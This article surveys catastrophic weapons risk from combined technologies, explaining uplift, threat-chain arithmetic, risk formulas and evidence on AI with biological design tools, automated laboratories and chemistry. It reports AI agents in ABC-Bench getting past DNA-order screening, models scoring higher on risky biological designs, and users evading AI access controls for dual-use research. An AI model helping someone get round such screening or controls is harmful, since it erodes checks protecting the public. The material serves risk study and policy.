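# Catastrophic risk from combined technologies, and how to tell when a weapons threshold is near

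## What are emerging technologies, weapons thresholds and indicators?

An emerging technology is one that is still improving fast and whose eventual uses nobody can yet list with confidence. Current examples include artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology (engineering living things to do something new) and additive manufacturing, or 3D printing (building objects layer by layer). Specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons follow these technologies because each might make some part of building or using such a weapon easier. They also worry about someone using two or more technologies together towards one end, which much of the literature calls convergence.

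A weapons threshold is a level of capability, material, time or risk at which a stated response is due. An indicator is something observable whose change suggests a threshold is nearer. A government might set a threshold for how much weapons-usable uranium another country can accumulate before it acts. An AI company might set one for how much its model can help an amateur develop a weapon before the company restricts access.

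Nearly all these technologies are dual use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. In *A Critical Juncture*, Vestergaard (2025) describes peaceful uses of AI, such as nuclear operators predicting when equipment will need maintenance and disease-surveillance services spotting outbreaks early. An observer can therefore infer very little about someone's intent from their buying a printer or subscribing to an AI model, and banning these technologies would prevent a great deal of legitimate work.

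### What limits each kind of weapon

Each weapon class has its own main obstacle. For nuclear weapons it is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes industrial plant, money and usually years. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactivity without a nuclear explosion, require a strong radioactive source of the kind that hospitals and industry hold under licence. Chemical weapons require precursors, the ingredient chemicals, and people who can handle very toxic substances without poisoning themselves. For biological weapons the main limit is skill, both in doing the laboratory work and in handling its products safely. In *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), an expert working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, noted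 that the technology for synthesising viruses was becoming more accessible while the "intangible skills" remained in relatively few facilities.

These characterisations are rough, and experts dispute how well some of them still hold, but they explain why the same advance can matter a lot for one class of weapon and hardly at all for another. A model that explains physics clearly does not supply the uranium needed for a nuclear weapon. Where practical laboratory skill has been scarce, a model that helps troubleshoot a procedure at least addresses that shortage.

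### When a technology becomes a threat

A technology can be new and powerful without posing a new danger. A 2022 workshop at the US National Defense University defined an emerging threat as the combination of a new capability, a vulnerability and actors able to exploit it, in ways that are hard to mitigate.

The last condition excludes problems that a practical countermeasure could soon fix. Suppose a new tool lets anyone forge the test certificates that come with industrial parts. The capability is real, buyers who trust paper certificates are vulnerable, and plenty of people could use the tool. But if buyers can confirm each certificate with the laboratory that issued it, the problem may go away after a few months. It becomes an emerging threat in the workshop's sense only if no such check exists, or if the check is too slow or too expensive for buyers to adopt.

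Alarming accounts most often skip the condition about actors. According to the summary from the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), the participants blamed a "hype cycle" in which people stress the dangers of a technology and ignore the expertise and resources needed to use it. They concluded that social, cultural, political and economic factors turn an emerging technology into an emerging threat. Additive manufacturing shows why owning a machine is not enough to make someone a capable actor, even though enthusiasts talk of printing anything, anywhere. Vestergaard points out that sophisticated applications still require significant and varied skills, as well as new digital designs, specially developed printers and extensive finishing, which accounts for more than half of production time.

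A definition like this works as a checklist but not as a measurement. It leaves out how severe the harm would be, and whether a problem "resists mitigation" depends on who is trying to mitigate it and how long they have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses an older national security formula that includes severity, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. *Converging Risks* warns against reading the formula literally. Attackers adapt and defenses shift vulnerabilities around, so the three quantities don't stay independent, though multiplying them implies that they do. Both schemes are useful mainly because they force anyone who claims that a technology is dangerous to say who would use it, against what weakness, and why nobody could stop them.

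### Threat chains, uplift and baselines

A threat chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed before a weapon causes harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model cyberattacks this way and call the structure an AND-gate because the attack fails if any required step fails. A step can itself be an OR-gate, meaning that any one of several methods is enough to complete it. For example, an intruder may get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. The same structure suits weapons, although Anterola and colleagues found the public evidence on biological risk too limited to support defensible numbers.

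The bottleneck is the step that most limits the chance of overall success. Suppose a process has four steps, A, B, C and D, and almost everyone who reaches D fails there. A technology that makes B trivial will look impressive in a demonstration of B, but it will change the final outcome very little. A combination of technologies can have a larger effect, because one might make B easier while another makes D easier, and the chances of success at each step multiply.

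The hard step often depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. An experienced baker, for example, can feel when dough is ready, which is difficult to learn from a recipe. Much laboratory work requires similar skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* describes a large gap between using an AI system to write up a design and carrying out that design at the bench, especially for people without relevant expertise. The paper uses the term "real uplift" only for help that carries over to the bench. Most earlier studies had looked at written plans.

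Uplift is how much more a person can do with a technology than without it. Organisations define the word differently, so two of them can both report "little uplift" after measuring different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects their definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, count any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used the word for studies of how bad actors might use AI systems to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

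Even with an agreed definition, the size of the uplift depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge that the comparison group has. Suppose 10 people in 100 can complete some step with only an internet connection, 15 can if they also have last year's free AI model, and 18 can if they have this year's model instead. The new model's uplift is eight people compared with the internet alone and three compared with last year's model. Both figures are correct, but a company that always compares its new model with whatever is already public could report a small uplift every year while the total help available to an amateur kept growing.

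One company's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts only "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools". The clause has a sensible basis, because withholding something that anyone can find elsewhere achieves little. But it also means that the baseline rises every time someone else releases a capable model. The evaluation instead criticizes the company for never specifying how much uplift is material.

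Uplift also varies with the person. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates four kinds of user:

- Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back.
- Organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure, so the same information goes further.
- Insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards built into an AI model less effective against them.
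- States have such high baselines that their relative uplift may be small, though a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when it reaches specialists with advanced equipment and proprietary data.

A study of students with no laboratory experience therefore says little about a state programme, and the reverse is just as true.

### Indicators, thresholds and responses

People often confuse indicators, thresholds and responses. Suppose a town on a river paints a mark on the pier of its bridge. The height of the water is the indicator, and the mark is the threshold. The response is to close the low road and move people out of the nearest houses when the water reaches the mark. Because moving people takes several hours, the mark is well below the level at which water would enter the houses.

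The three can fail separately. Debris can jam the gauge and make the reading wrong. The council may have set the mark too high, so even an accurate reading comes too late. Or the water may reach the mark while officials are still arguing about whether to wake everyone up. Repairing the gauge would not fix the other two problems. The town can also choose an earlier indicator, such as rainfall in the hills, which would give some hours of extra warning but cause more false alarms.

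AI companies' safety policies have the same parts. Anterola and colleagues describe companies setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and strengthening safety, security or governance measures when a model crosses one. The indicators include scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A river's height directly determines whether houses flood, but a benchmark score is only a proxy for an ability that nobody can responsibly test in full. The score can rise without the ability rising, or lag behind it. A headline score is therefore a reason to examine more closely whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it is seldom enough to decide.

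An if-then rule is a commitment, made in advance, to take a given action if a given indicator or capability appears. Such rules are attractive because people agree on the response before they are under pressure to explain the evidence away. Experts at a workshop alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris strongly supported if-then rules for biological risk, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. They also wanted the field to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators, which suggests that work on such indicators is still new.

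### How the concern with combinations arose

For most of the past seventy years, governments handled these weapons one class at a time, each with its own treaty and specialists. The first problems arose at the boundary between chemistry and biology. Toxins, which are poisons made by living things, fall under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The diplomats negotiating the chemical treaty in the late 1980s concentrated on the industrial processes that states had used to make chemical warfare agents. But industry was already using living organisms or their enzymes to make a substantial number of chemicals, and the share grew.

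The OPCW and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry discussed the problem at a joint meeting in Zagreb in 2007. In *The convergence of biology and chemistry*, Tucker (2010) argued that the chemical treaty's routine inspections did not cover biological production processes, and that this gap would probably widen as the technology advanced. He wanted more inspections with a broader scope.

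The OPCW's own working group, which first met in November 2011 and reported in June 2014, was less alarmed. It observed that many articles on the subject dealt with what was theoretically possible, but few with what was realistically achievable. It judged the threat from the chemical synthesis of toxins and similar molecules to be low at the time, because of practical limits on scale and complexity. This is largely compatible with Tucker's view, since he was writing about what inspectors would miss and the group was assessing what an offender could achieve. On the legal point, the group came closer to Tucker's position, taking the view that any process designed to form a chemical substance should count as "produced by synthesis" under the treaty's rules for declaring plants.

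The OPCW also asked the group whether it was possible to identify "triggers or early-warning indicators" for game-changing events in science. The report's response reviews nanotechnology and lists other disciplines that were converging with chemistry, but it proposes no indicators.

Later work covered more technologies. *Emergence and Convergence* (Bajema, 2018), a National Defense University study, surveyed experts about the risks and opportunities that a range of emerging technologies presented for weapons of mass destruction. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. In Switzerland, Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) conference series still brings people together to discuss what converging disciplines mean for the two treaties and for export controls. AI then became the main focus. The Future of Life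 Institute, an advocacy and grantmaking organisation, based its *AI Convergence* programme on the claims that AI is uniquely able to amplify the risks of other technologies and that policymakers had examined each technology in isolation.

Governments took up the wider version in 2025 through the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, a G7-led group of 31 members formed in 2002. Canada, which held the presidency, convened a workshop that June at Wilton Park, a British conference centre. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) describes earlier efforts on weapons-relevant technologies as largely "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc". Participants called for regular horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of technical change, and for a common framework to assess the risks. By the end of Canada's presidency, the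 Global Partnership (2025) had launched a strategy and action plan covering AI, 3D printing, uncrewed aircraft and gene editing, among other technologies.

In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a think tank founded by atomic scientists in 1945, finished an 18-month project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the report. More than 300 people took part in the project's workshops. The report argues that AI risk arises from interactions between increasingly capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure around them, rather than within any single domain. Like most of the work since Zagreb, it draws heavily on meetings of experts. Experts are well placed to judge which interactions are plausible, but their agreement in a workshop is weak evidence of how large those interactions would be.

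## Why might a combination be more dangerous than its parts?

The probability of completing a threat chain is the probability of passing the first step, times the probability of passing the second given success at the first, and so on to the last step. Anterola and colleagues point out that this is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly, even when the steps depend on one another, provided each figure is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Much of the case for worrying about combinations comes from this arithmetic. The rest comes from factors outside the chain, such as how many people try and how well anyone can respond.

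### A worked example

Suppose a process has four steps, each of which succeeds one time in ten. Technology A raises the chance of success on each of steps 1 and 2 to one in two and does nothing for the others. Technology B does the same for steps 3 and 4.

| Technologies in use | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
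| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0025 (1 in 400) |
| B only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0025 (1 in 400) |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 (1 in 16) |

Each technology alone raises the overall chance by 0.0024, so the two separate effects add up to 0.0048. Together, the technologies raise it by 0.0624, 13 times as much. The difference, 0.0576, is the interaction effect, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects.

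A threshold that looks sensible can therefore miss a dangerous combination. Suppose a regulator restricts any tool that raises the overall chance of success to 1 in 100. The regulator tests A, finds a chance of 1 in 400 and approves it, then tests B from the same baseline and approves that too. People who use both now succeed 1 time in 16, although both tests were accurate. If the regulator had included A in the baseline when testing B, B's uplift would have been 0.06 instead of 0.0024, and B would have failed.

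Some researchers hold that an AI tool for biology adds to real-world risk only if it changes the chain by itself. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model of proteins, disputes this. It cites a 2020 analysis in which Sandberg and Nelson showed mathematically that easing several steps raises the chance of success, because it effectively shortens the chain. Similarly, in the four-step example, a technology that makes one step certain in effect removes it and multiplies the chance of success by ten. Sandberg and Nelson's result assumes that events and actors follow a power law, a distribution in which small cases are common and very large ones are rare but not negligible. The ESM3 paper also suggests that the model could ease four of the seven steps in a standard chain, but this is a subjective judgement of plausibility and does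 not indicate how much easier each step would become.

### What can change the answer

The figure of 13 comes from measuring effects by subtraction. Measured as ratios, A and B each multiply the chance by 25, and together they multiply it by 625, which is 25 times 25, so there is no interaction on that scale. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that two technologies "interact" means little without a stated scale. Expected casualties depend on the absolute rise, while the ratio is more useful for applying a result to a different starting point.

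Overlap matters more than the choice of scale. If A and B give the same help with steps 1 and 2, raising both to 0.5, the second technology adds nothing and the overall chance stays at 0.0025. The result is intermediate if they provide different routes through the same steps. A person then fails a step only by failing on every route, so two independent routes with a 0.5 chance each give a 0.75 chance of completing it. With two steps at 0.75 and two at 0.1, the overall chance is about 0.0056, a little over twice what one technology achieves and far below 0.0625. Anterola and colleagues warn that entering a single small number for a step with several substitutable routes makes the overall estimate too low.

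If there is also a fifth step that succeeds one time in a thousand and that neither technology affects, the chance of success with both technologies falls to 0.0000625, or 1 in 16,000. That is still 625 times the original chance of one in ten million, a ratio that would sound terrifying if quoted alone. But even perfect help with the other four steps couldn't raise the chance above 0.001. Finding out whether real weapons have a fixed step like this requires evidence about materials and hands-on skill.

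People who can do one step also tend to be able to do the others, which makes it misleading to multiply separate pass rates. Suppose one person in ten can do all four steps every time, and everyone else fails all of them. A tester who tried a fresh group of people on each step would find a pass rate of 0.1 each time, multiply, and report 1 in 10,000, when the true figure is 1 in 10. Now suppose A gives the less able people an even chance on steps 1 and 2, and B does the same for steps 3 and 4. Neither technology alone changes the overall chance, because with only A these people still fail at step 3, and with only B they still fail at step 1. With both, one in 16 of them succeeds, and the overall chance rises from 10 to about 16 in 100. The starting risk is a thousand times higher than in the first example and the proportional rise is much smaller, but the entire rise comes from the combination.

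In their biology model, Anterola and colleagues account for the correlation between steps by making each step's chance of success conditional on the actor's skill level, so the figures already reflect a capable team's general competence. Their cyber model omits this correlation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes further problems with chain models of cyberattacks. AI's help with one step often has to be counted at another. If modellers assume that an attacker's preparation always succeeds, AI cannot raise the probability of that step above 100%, so they have to enter the benefit at a later step, perhaps as better odds of evading antivirus software. A step can also partly succeed, which may make later steps less likely to succeed or raise the victim's recovery costs. And if an attack is of an entirely new type, modellers do not know what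 to model. This last problem is serious for combinations, because two technologies together may make possible an attack that nobody has modelled as a chain.

### More people able to try

A technology can raise the risk by increasing the number of attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues express expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by a success. If three technologies each doubled a different factor, expected harm would rise eightfold. They note that the number of attempted cyberattacks may eventually depend on the AI's capabilities and hardly at all on the number of attackers, because autonomous software works at machine speed.

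Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assigns numbers to a product of this sort for biological attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single hard step blocks every attempt, and described layers of defence that each have holes. Righetti observes that removing more than one layer can have a multiplicative effect. The model therefore adds hypothetical AI capabilities cumulatively, starting with coaching in laboratory work and help with planning an operation.

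With both in place and no new safeguards, the estimated number of people able to do the technical work rises from about 89,000 to about 981,000. The yearly chance that such an attack causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. This chance grows about sevenfold while the number of able people grows elevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes that newly able people are less likely to try than trained specialists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, or to 50,000 if AI also helps with scientific discovery.

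These figures are one analyst's judgements, and they are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them, so the top of the range without AI is above the central estimate with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records gave similar medians of 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. But they were reviewing Righetti's analysis when they gave these estimates, so their agreement is not fully independent. Righetti also points out that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

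### When the number of actors keeps growing

Righetti compares two fixed situations. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, ask what happens if the number of potentially dangerous actors grows year after year. They call any individual or organisation with access to a dangerous technology an agent, and give each agent the same small chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With *n* agents over *T* years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

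1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

If there are always 100 agents and *p* is one in 100,000, the accumulated chance reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after about 3,000 years. Shovelain and Turchin then let the number of agents grow exponentially, because falling prices allow more people to buy dangerous equipment. They take the growth rate from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They suggest growth could be even faster, because wealth is so unevenly spread that halving a price may triple the number of people who can afford it.

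In their main example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years. They called this the "dangerous decade" and thought it could start as early as the 2020s. Making each agent ten times less dangerous delays this rise by only about five years. In another version, the technology itself also becomes more dangerous over time, and the chance of catastrophe goes from negligible to near certain in a single doubling.

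The paper is an unfinished draft with the authors' queries still in the text, including one about how to stop a probability from rising above 1. The formula behind the ten-year climb has two errors. It makes the number of agents grow 2.7-fold every two years instead of twofold, and it counts the newest agents as if they had all been active from the start. With both errors fixed, the climb takes about 16 years. The risk still stays low for a long period and then rises steeply, because a constant risk per agent and an exponentially growing number of agents always produce that pattern.

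So the conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that each new agent is as dangerous as the first. In Righetti's model, by contrast, a trained specialist is at least five times as likely to make an attempt in a given year as a science graduate without the same training. If cheap equipment mostly reaches people with less skill and less interest in causing harm, the average danger per agent falls as the number of agents rises, and the curve flattens. Growth could also stop if a smaller catastrophe halted technological progress before a larger one became possible, as Shovelain and Turchin themselves note.

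The model leaves out interactions between risks, as the paper acknowledges, so it describes many dangers growing separately. It supports the claim that total risk can rise quickly, but it is not evidence that any two technologies are more dangerous together than apart.

### Safeguards built for a different technology

Defences usually assume that something is difficult for an attacker. For example, a bank that recognises its customers by voice over the telephone assumes that their voices are hard to imitate. A thief needs both an account number and a convincing imitation of the customer's voice, so leaked account numbers or good voice-cloning software alone would do the bank little harm. A thief who has both can pass the check, even though the bank has changed nothing.

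Government watch-lists of chemicals depend on a similar assumption, that new toxic compounds appear slowly enough for officials to list them. The Future of Life Institute says that AI systems have generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons, and that most of these compounds and their key precursors were on no government list because they were new. The design tool becomes dangerous when combined with a means of making the compounds, and the list would then not stop someone from buying the ingredients. The gap that Tucker saw in chemical inspections, which did not cover biological production, arose in much the same way.

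Bypassing a safeguard changes the chain more abruptly than improving skills does. If a check stops 95 of every 100 attempts, and a new technology takes attempts outside the check's scope, the chance of getting past it rises nearly twentyfold, from 0.05 to nearly 1, even if no one becomes more skilled. But such a gap may be easy to close. Officials can list chemicals by family instead of one at a time, and a bank can ask for a second proof of identity.

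### One crisis feeding another

The Future of Life Institute distinguishes convergence by technology from convergence by security environment. As an example of the second, AI could make nuclear war more likely without helping anyone build a bomb. Better surveillance might reveal where a country keeps its nuclear forces, making them a weaker deterrent, and AI-generated disinformation might escalate a confrontation.

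The Federation of American Scientists argues that misperception can make a combination more dangerous. Outsiders find it very hard to judge what a rival's military AI can do, and governments have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal its abilities. In a crisis, officials may assume the worst and escalate in response to a capability that barely works. Automation also leaves them less time to discover the mistake. The Federation draws on normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them.

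A chain of probabilities describes such a process poorly, because each side's moves change the other's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates linear routes to harm, which run step by step, from non-linear ones with feedback and cascading failures. It classes AI-assisted CBRN misuse as linear, with a malicious person, a capable model and a direct path to harm. That seems right for a single attacker with a single tool, and it supports using the chain model there. The linear description fits less well if the attack happens during another emergency.

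One emergency can weaken the response to the next by using up money and attention. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* tries to estimate how much this matters by projecting 19 indicators of growth and decline to 2075 under scenarios that include runaway AI, a world war and an accidental release from a synthetic biology laboratory. In the projections, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within about 25 years, but there may be no visible recovery in that time after several in quick succession.

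Most of the contrast between single and joint catastrophes comes from the projections' assumptions. For single catastrophes, the projections generally assume that growth slows. For joint ones, they assume a sharp reversal with little room for a rebound, and in the worst case they also multiply the damage by 1.1 to 1.3. That multiplier isn't based on any measurement. The projections therefore show what would happen if crises amplified one another to this degree, but not whether they do.

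### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

All these mechanisms fit into the Federation of American Scientists' formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the people who might cause harm, and is itself intent times capability. Vulnerability means the weak points in technical systems and institutions through which a threat can take effect. Consequence is the resulting harm, including harm that spreads from one system to another. In the Federation's example, polio vaccination greatly reduced both people's vulnerability and the effective threat, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists.

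The Federation's main claim about AI is that it may raise all three terms in the formula at once, by making attackers more capable, adding complexity in which faults go unnoticed, and shortening the time available for a response. If each term rose by half, the product would more than triple. The literature on terrorism, however, gives good reasons to heed the warning but not to calculate with the formula.

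US agencies have calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Here, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) examined methods based on this formula and argued that its limitations could undermine officials' decisions about where to spend money.

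Attackers can change their plans in response to a defender's risk estimate, so methods that work for natural hazards such as earthquakes can fail here. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker then picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong.

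Attackers may also know more than defenders. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance. The formula gives B the higher risk, so the defender spends the whole budget guarding against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, 40% of the time they will learn that it won't and switch to A. With the example's invented figures, guarding lightly against both plans saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for guarding heavily against B alone. A technology that only helped attackers check their plans would therefore change the threat, even if it made no step of any plan easier.

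Multiplying the averages of the formula's terms also gives the wrong answer when the terms move together. Consider two sites where a successful attack would do equal harm. At the first, threat and vulnerability are both 1 on half of all days and both 0 on the other half. At the second, both are 0.6 every day. The first site's averages are both 0.5, so it scores 0.25. The second scores 0.36, so the formula ranks it as more dangerous. The true figure for the first site is 0.5, because threat and vulnerability are high on the same days. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, stress that correlations can reverse the formula's rankings in this way. A technology that raises threat and vulnerability together creates this kind of correlation. Scoring each term from 1 to 5 can add further error, since a 4 need not mean twice as much as a 2.

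Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, calling expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. Replying to Brown and Cox, Ezell objected that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. Brown and Cox are more convincing on ranking targets and dividing budgets, but their criticism weakens the Federation's looser use of the formula, as a set of questions, much less.

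Brown and Cox recommend that defenders write down the whole range of attack probabilities consistent with what they know, rather than a single best estimate, and then choose the defence whose worst result across that range is least bad. For two new technologies, this would mean planning both for the case in which they help with different steps and for the case in which they overlap, at least until someone has tested them together.

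## Which combinations cause concern, and what has been shown?

Researchers have tested several of these technologies together, though mostly on a computer or with organisms that cannot harm people. We therefore grade each combination by how much of the obstacle someone has overcome. A combination is demonstrated if people have physically done what would remove the obstacle, even for a peaceful purpose. It is partly demonstrated if they have done this only on a computer or have removed only part of the obstacle. It is conjectured if the case rests on argument and scenarios.

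Each grade applies to one obstacle, so "demonstrated" does not mean that anyone could now complete the whole threat chain. An obstacle graded "conjectured" is not necessarily unlikely to be overcome, because no responsible laboratory would make a dangerous pathogen to settle the question. For some combinations, the best evidence ever published will come from work with a harmless substitute.

| Combination | Obstacle it might remove | Furthest result | Grade |
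|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with biological design tools | The expertise needed to design something that works | AI-designed viruses that kill bacteria; language models using design tools on a computer | Partly demonstrated |
| AI with automated or remote laboratories | The need for a laboratory and practised hands | Laboratories that choose and run their own experiments in ordinary research | Partly demonstrated |
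| AI with chemistry | The effort of finding toxic compounds that controls miss | Lists of candidate molecules on a computer | Partly demonstrated |
| Biology with chemistry | The need for a conventional chemical plant | Yeast that makes a complex medicine | Demonstrated for medicines |
| AI with conventional military systems | The limits of human speed and attention | Systems in service for decades | Demonstrated |
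| AI with nuclear command | The time and judgement that hold back escalation | Scenarios | Conjectured |

### Language models with biological design tools

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, sequences or organisms. Specialists build these tools for other specialists, and a beginner may not know which one to use or whether its output makes sense. A language model that could operate the tools might supply that knowledge. The combination would be dangerous only if the tools can design things that work in the real world and language models can run the tools well.

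The best evidence on the tools themselves came in August 2026, when the journal *Science* published work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. According to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, the team used two AI models trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Using one well-known bacteriophage as a template, the models generated nearly 300 complete new genomes. Sixteen produced working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*, including strains that had become resistant to the original virus. Designing a whole genome is much harder than designing a single gene, because genes interact and one bad change can disable the virus.

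A success rate of one in twenty is good enough for any laboratory that can build and test a few hundred designs. But this was an expert laboratory working with a very small genome, and the developers had deliberately kept viruses that infect people out of the training data. Inglesby and Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, called that exclusion commendable in a commentary in *Science*, but warned that further training could partly undo it. They considered it an open question how easily and to what extent this could happen. The medical case for the work is strong, because drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, and bacteria would develop resistance less easily to a mixture of bacteriophages than to a single one.

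The evidence that language models can run such tools comes only from computer-based tests. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) scored biological designs submitted by language models, giving riskier designs higher scores. The pooled score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475, about a third higher, after several rounds of work with design tools. Gains varied widely between models. Among those that stood out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gained 0.47, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.21, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 0.19.

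Models that started with low scores tended to gain more, which the researchers interpret as convergence towards a ceiling set by the tools. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that starts near a ceiling has little room to rise. But the tools also helped much less when they did not measure the property the task was about, which supports the researchers' interpretation, even though most models still improved somewhat. If the tools do set the ceiling, restricting the most capable design tools would reduce this risk more than restricting the most capable language models. However, the two pooled scores can't establish an interaction effect, because that would also require a score for someone using the tools without a language model.

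Design tools are spreading quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Some experts would rather develop specialised systems, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, than agents that plan and act by themselves. That would keep design tools and agents separate, but only for tools whose developers control access, because anyone can connect an agent to a tool that is free to download.

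Real users also appear to have sought help from AI. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that, between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances pathogens in the laboratory to study them. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern were associated with significant dual-use research and routinely evaded its access controls, but it did not conclude that an attack was imminent. These cases matter because trained researchers, and not only the amateurs who are usually the focus of concern, can use AI to save time or fill gaps in what they know.

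### AI with automated and remote laboratories

Automated laboratories might make it easier for someone who has a good design to produce it. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a year-long study that the OPCW requested from a group of scientific advisers, distinguishes two types. In a cloud laboratory, customers submit instructions over the internet and the provider's machines carry them out, so customers don't need their own equipment. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the last result to decide what to try next, which takes over some of the judgement that chemists learn through practice.

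Cloud laboratories and self-driving laboratories both already exist. Cloud laboratories sell their services to pharmaceutical and materials researchers, among others, and a 2025 RAND study identified 15 organisations that ran them. Self-driving laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but they are changing from custom-built systems into standard modules that other groups can reuse. Reviews that the advisers consulted found that these systems can speed up experiments and make them easier to reproduce.

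Language models can now write some of the instructions for laboratory robots. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks: writing code for robots that handle liquids, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and getting past the screening that suppliers apply to DNA orders. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. The agents did best on work that drew on published knowledge and well-documented protocols, and less well when a task required novel reasoning. The screening result matters most for combinations, because screening is one of the few checks between a digital design and a physical sample.

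Expectations about autonomous systems go out of date quickly. In 2025 Vestergaard thought that systems able to set and pursue their own goals might be a decade away, but noted that agents for specific tasks were already automating complex work. By March 2026 the OPCW advisers were describing agents that coordinate design, evaluation and optimisation, and pursue broad objectives for long periods with little human guidance.

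None of this shows a beginner using a remote laboratory to make something dangerous. The advisers say only that digital workflows could "in principle" let a user design and produce complex molecules without handling ingredients or equipment. They are more definite about the consequence for law enforcement, which has traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. A customer who sends instructions to someone else's laboratory may buy neither.

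But that customer has to send the instructions to a cloud laboratory, which can verify its customers, inspect their orders and record every step. Someone working alone in a garage has no such provider to check on them. Whether remote laboratories make misuse easier or harder therefore depends a great deal on how carefully providers check. The advisers see possible benefits for transparency, depending on how the systems are designed and governed. According to a 2025 review of self-driving laboratories that they cite, the safety and security concerns are manageable if people remain accountable and cybersecurity is robust.

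### AI with chemistry

The best-known experiment on any of these combinations began when the Swiss laboratory that hosts the *Spiez CONVERGENCE* conferences asked a computational toxicology company how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI systems. The company's model, MegaSyn, proposed new molecules that might make good medicines. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins repurposed it to propose toxic molecules instead, and published the results in March 2022.

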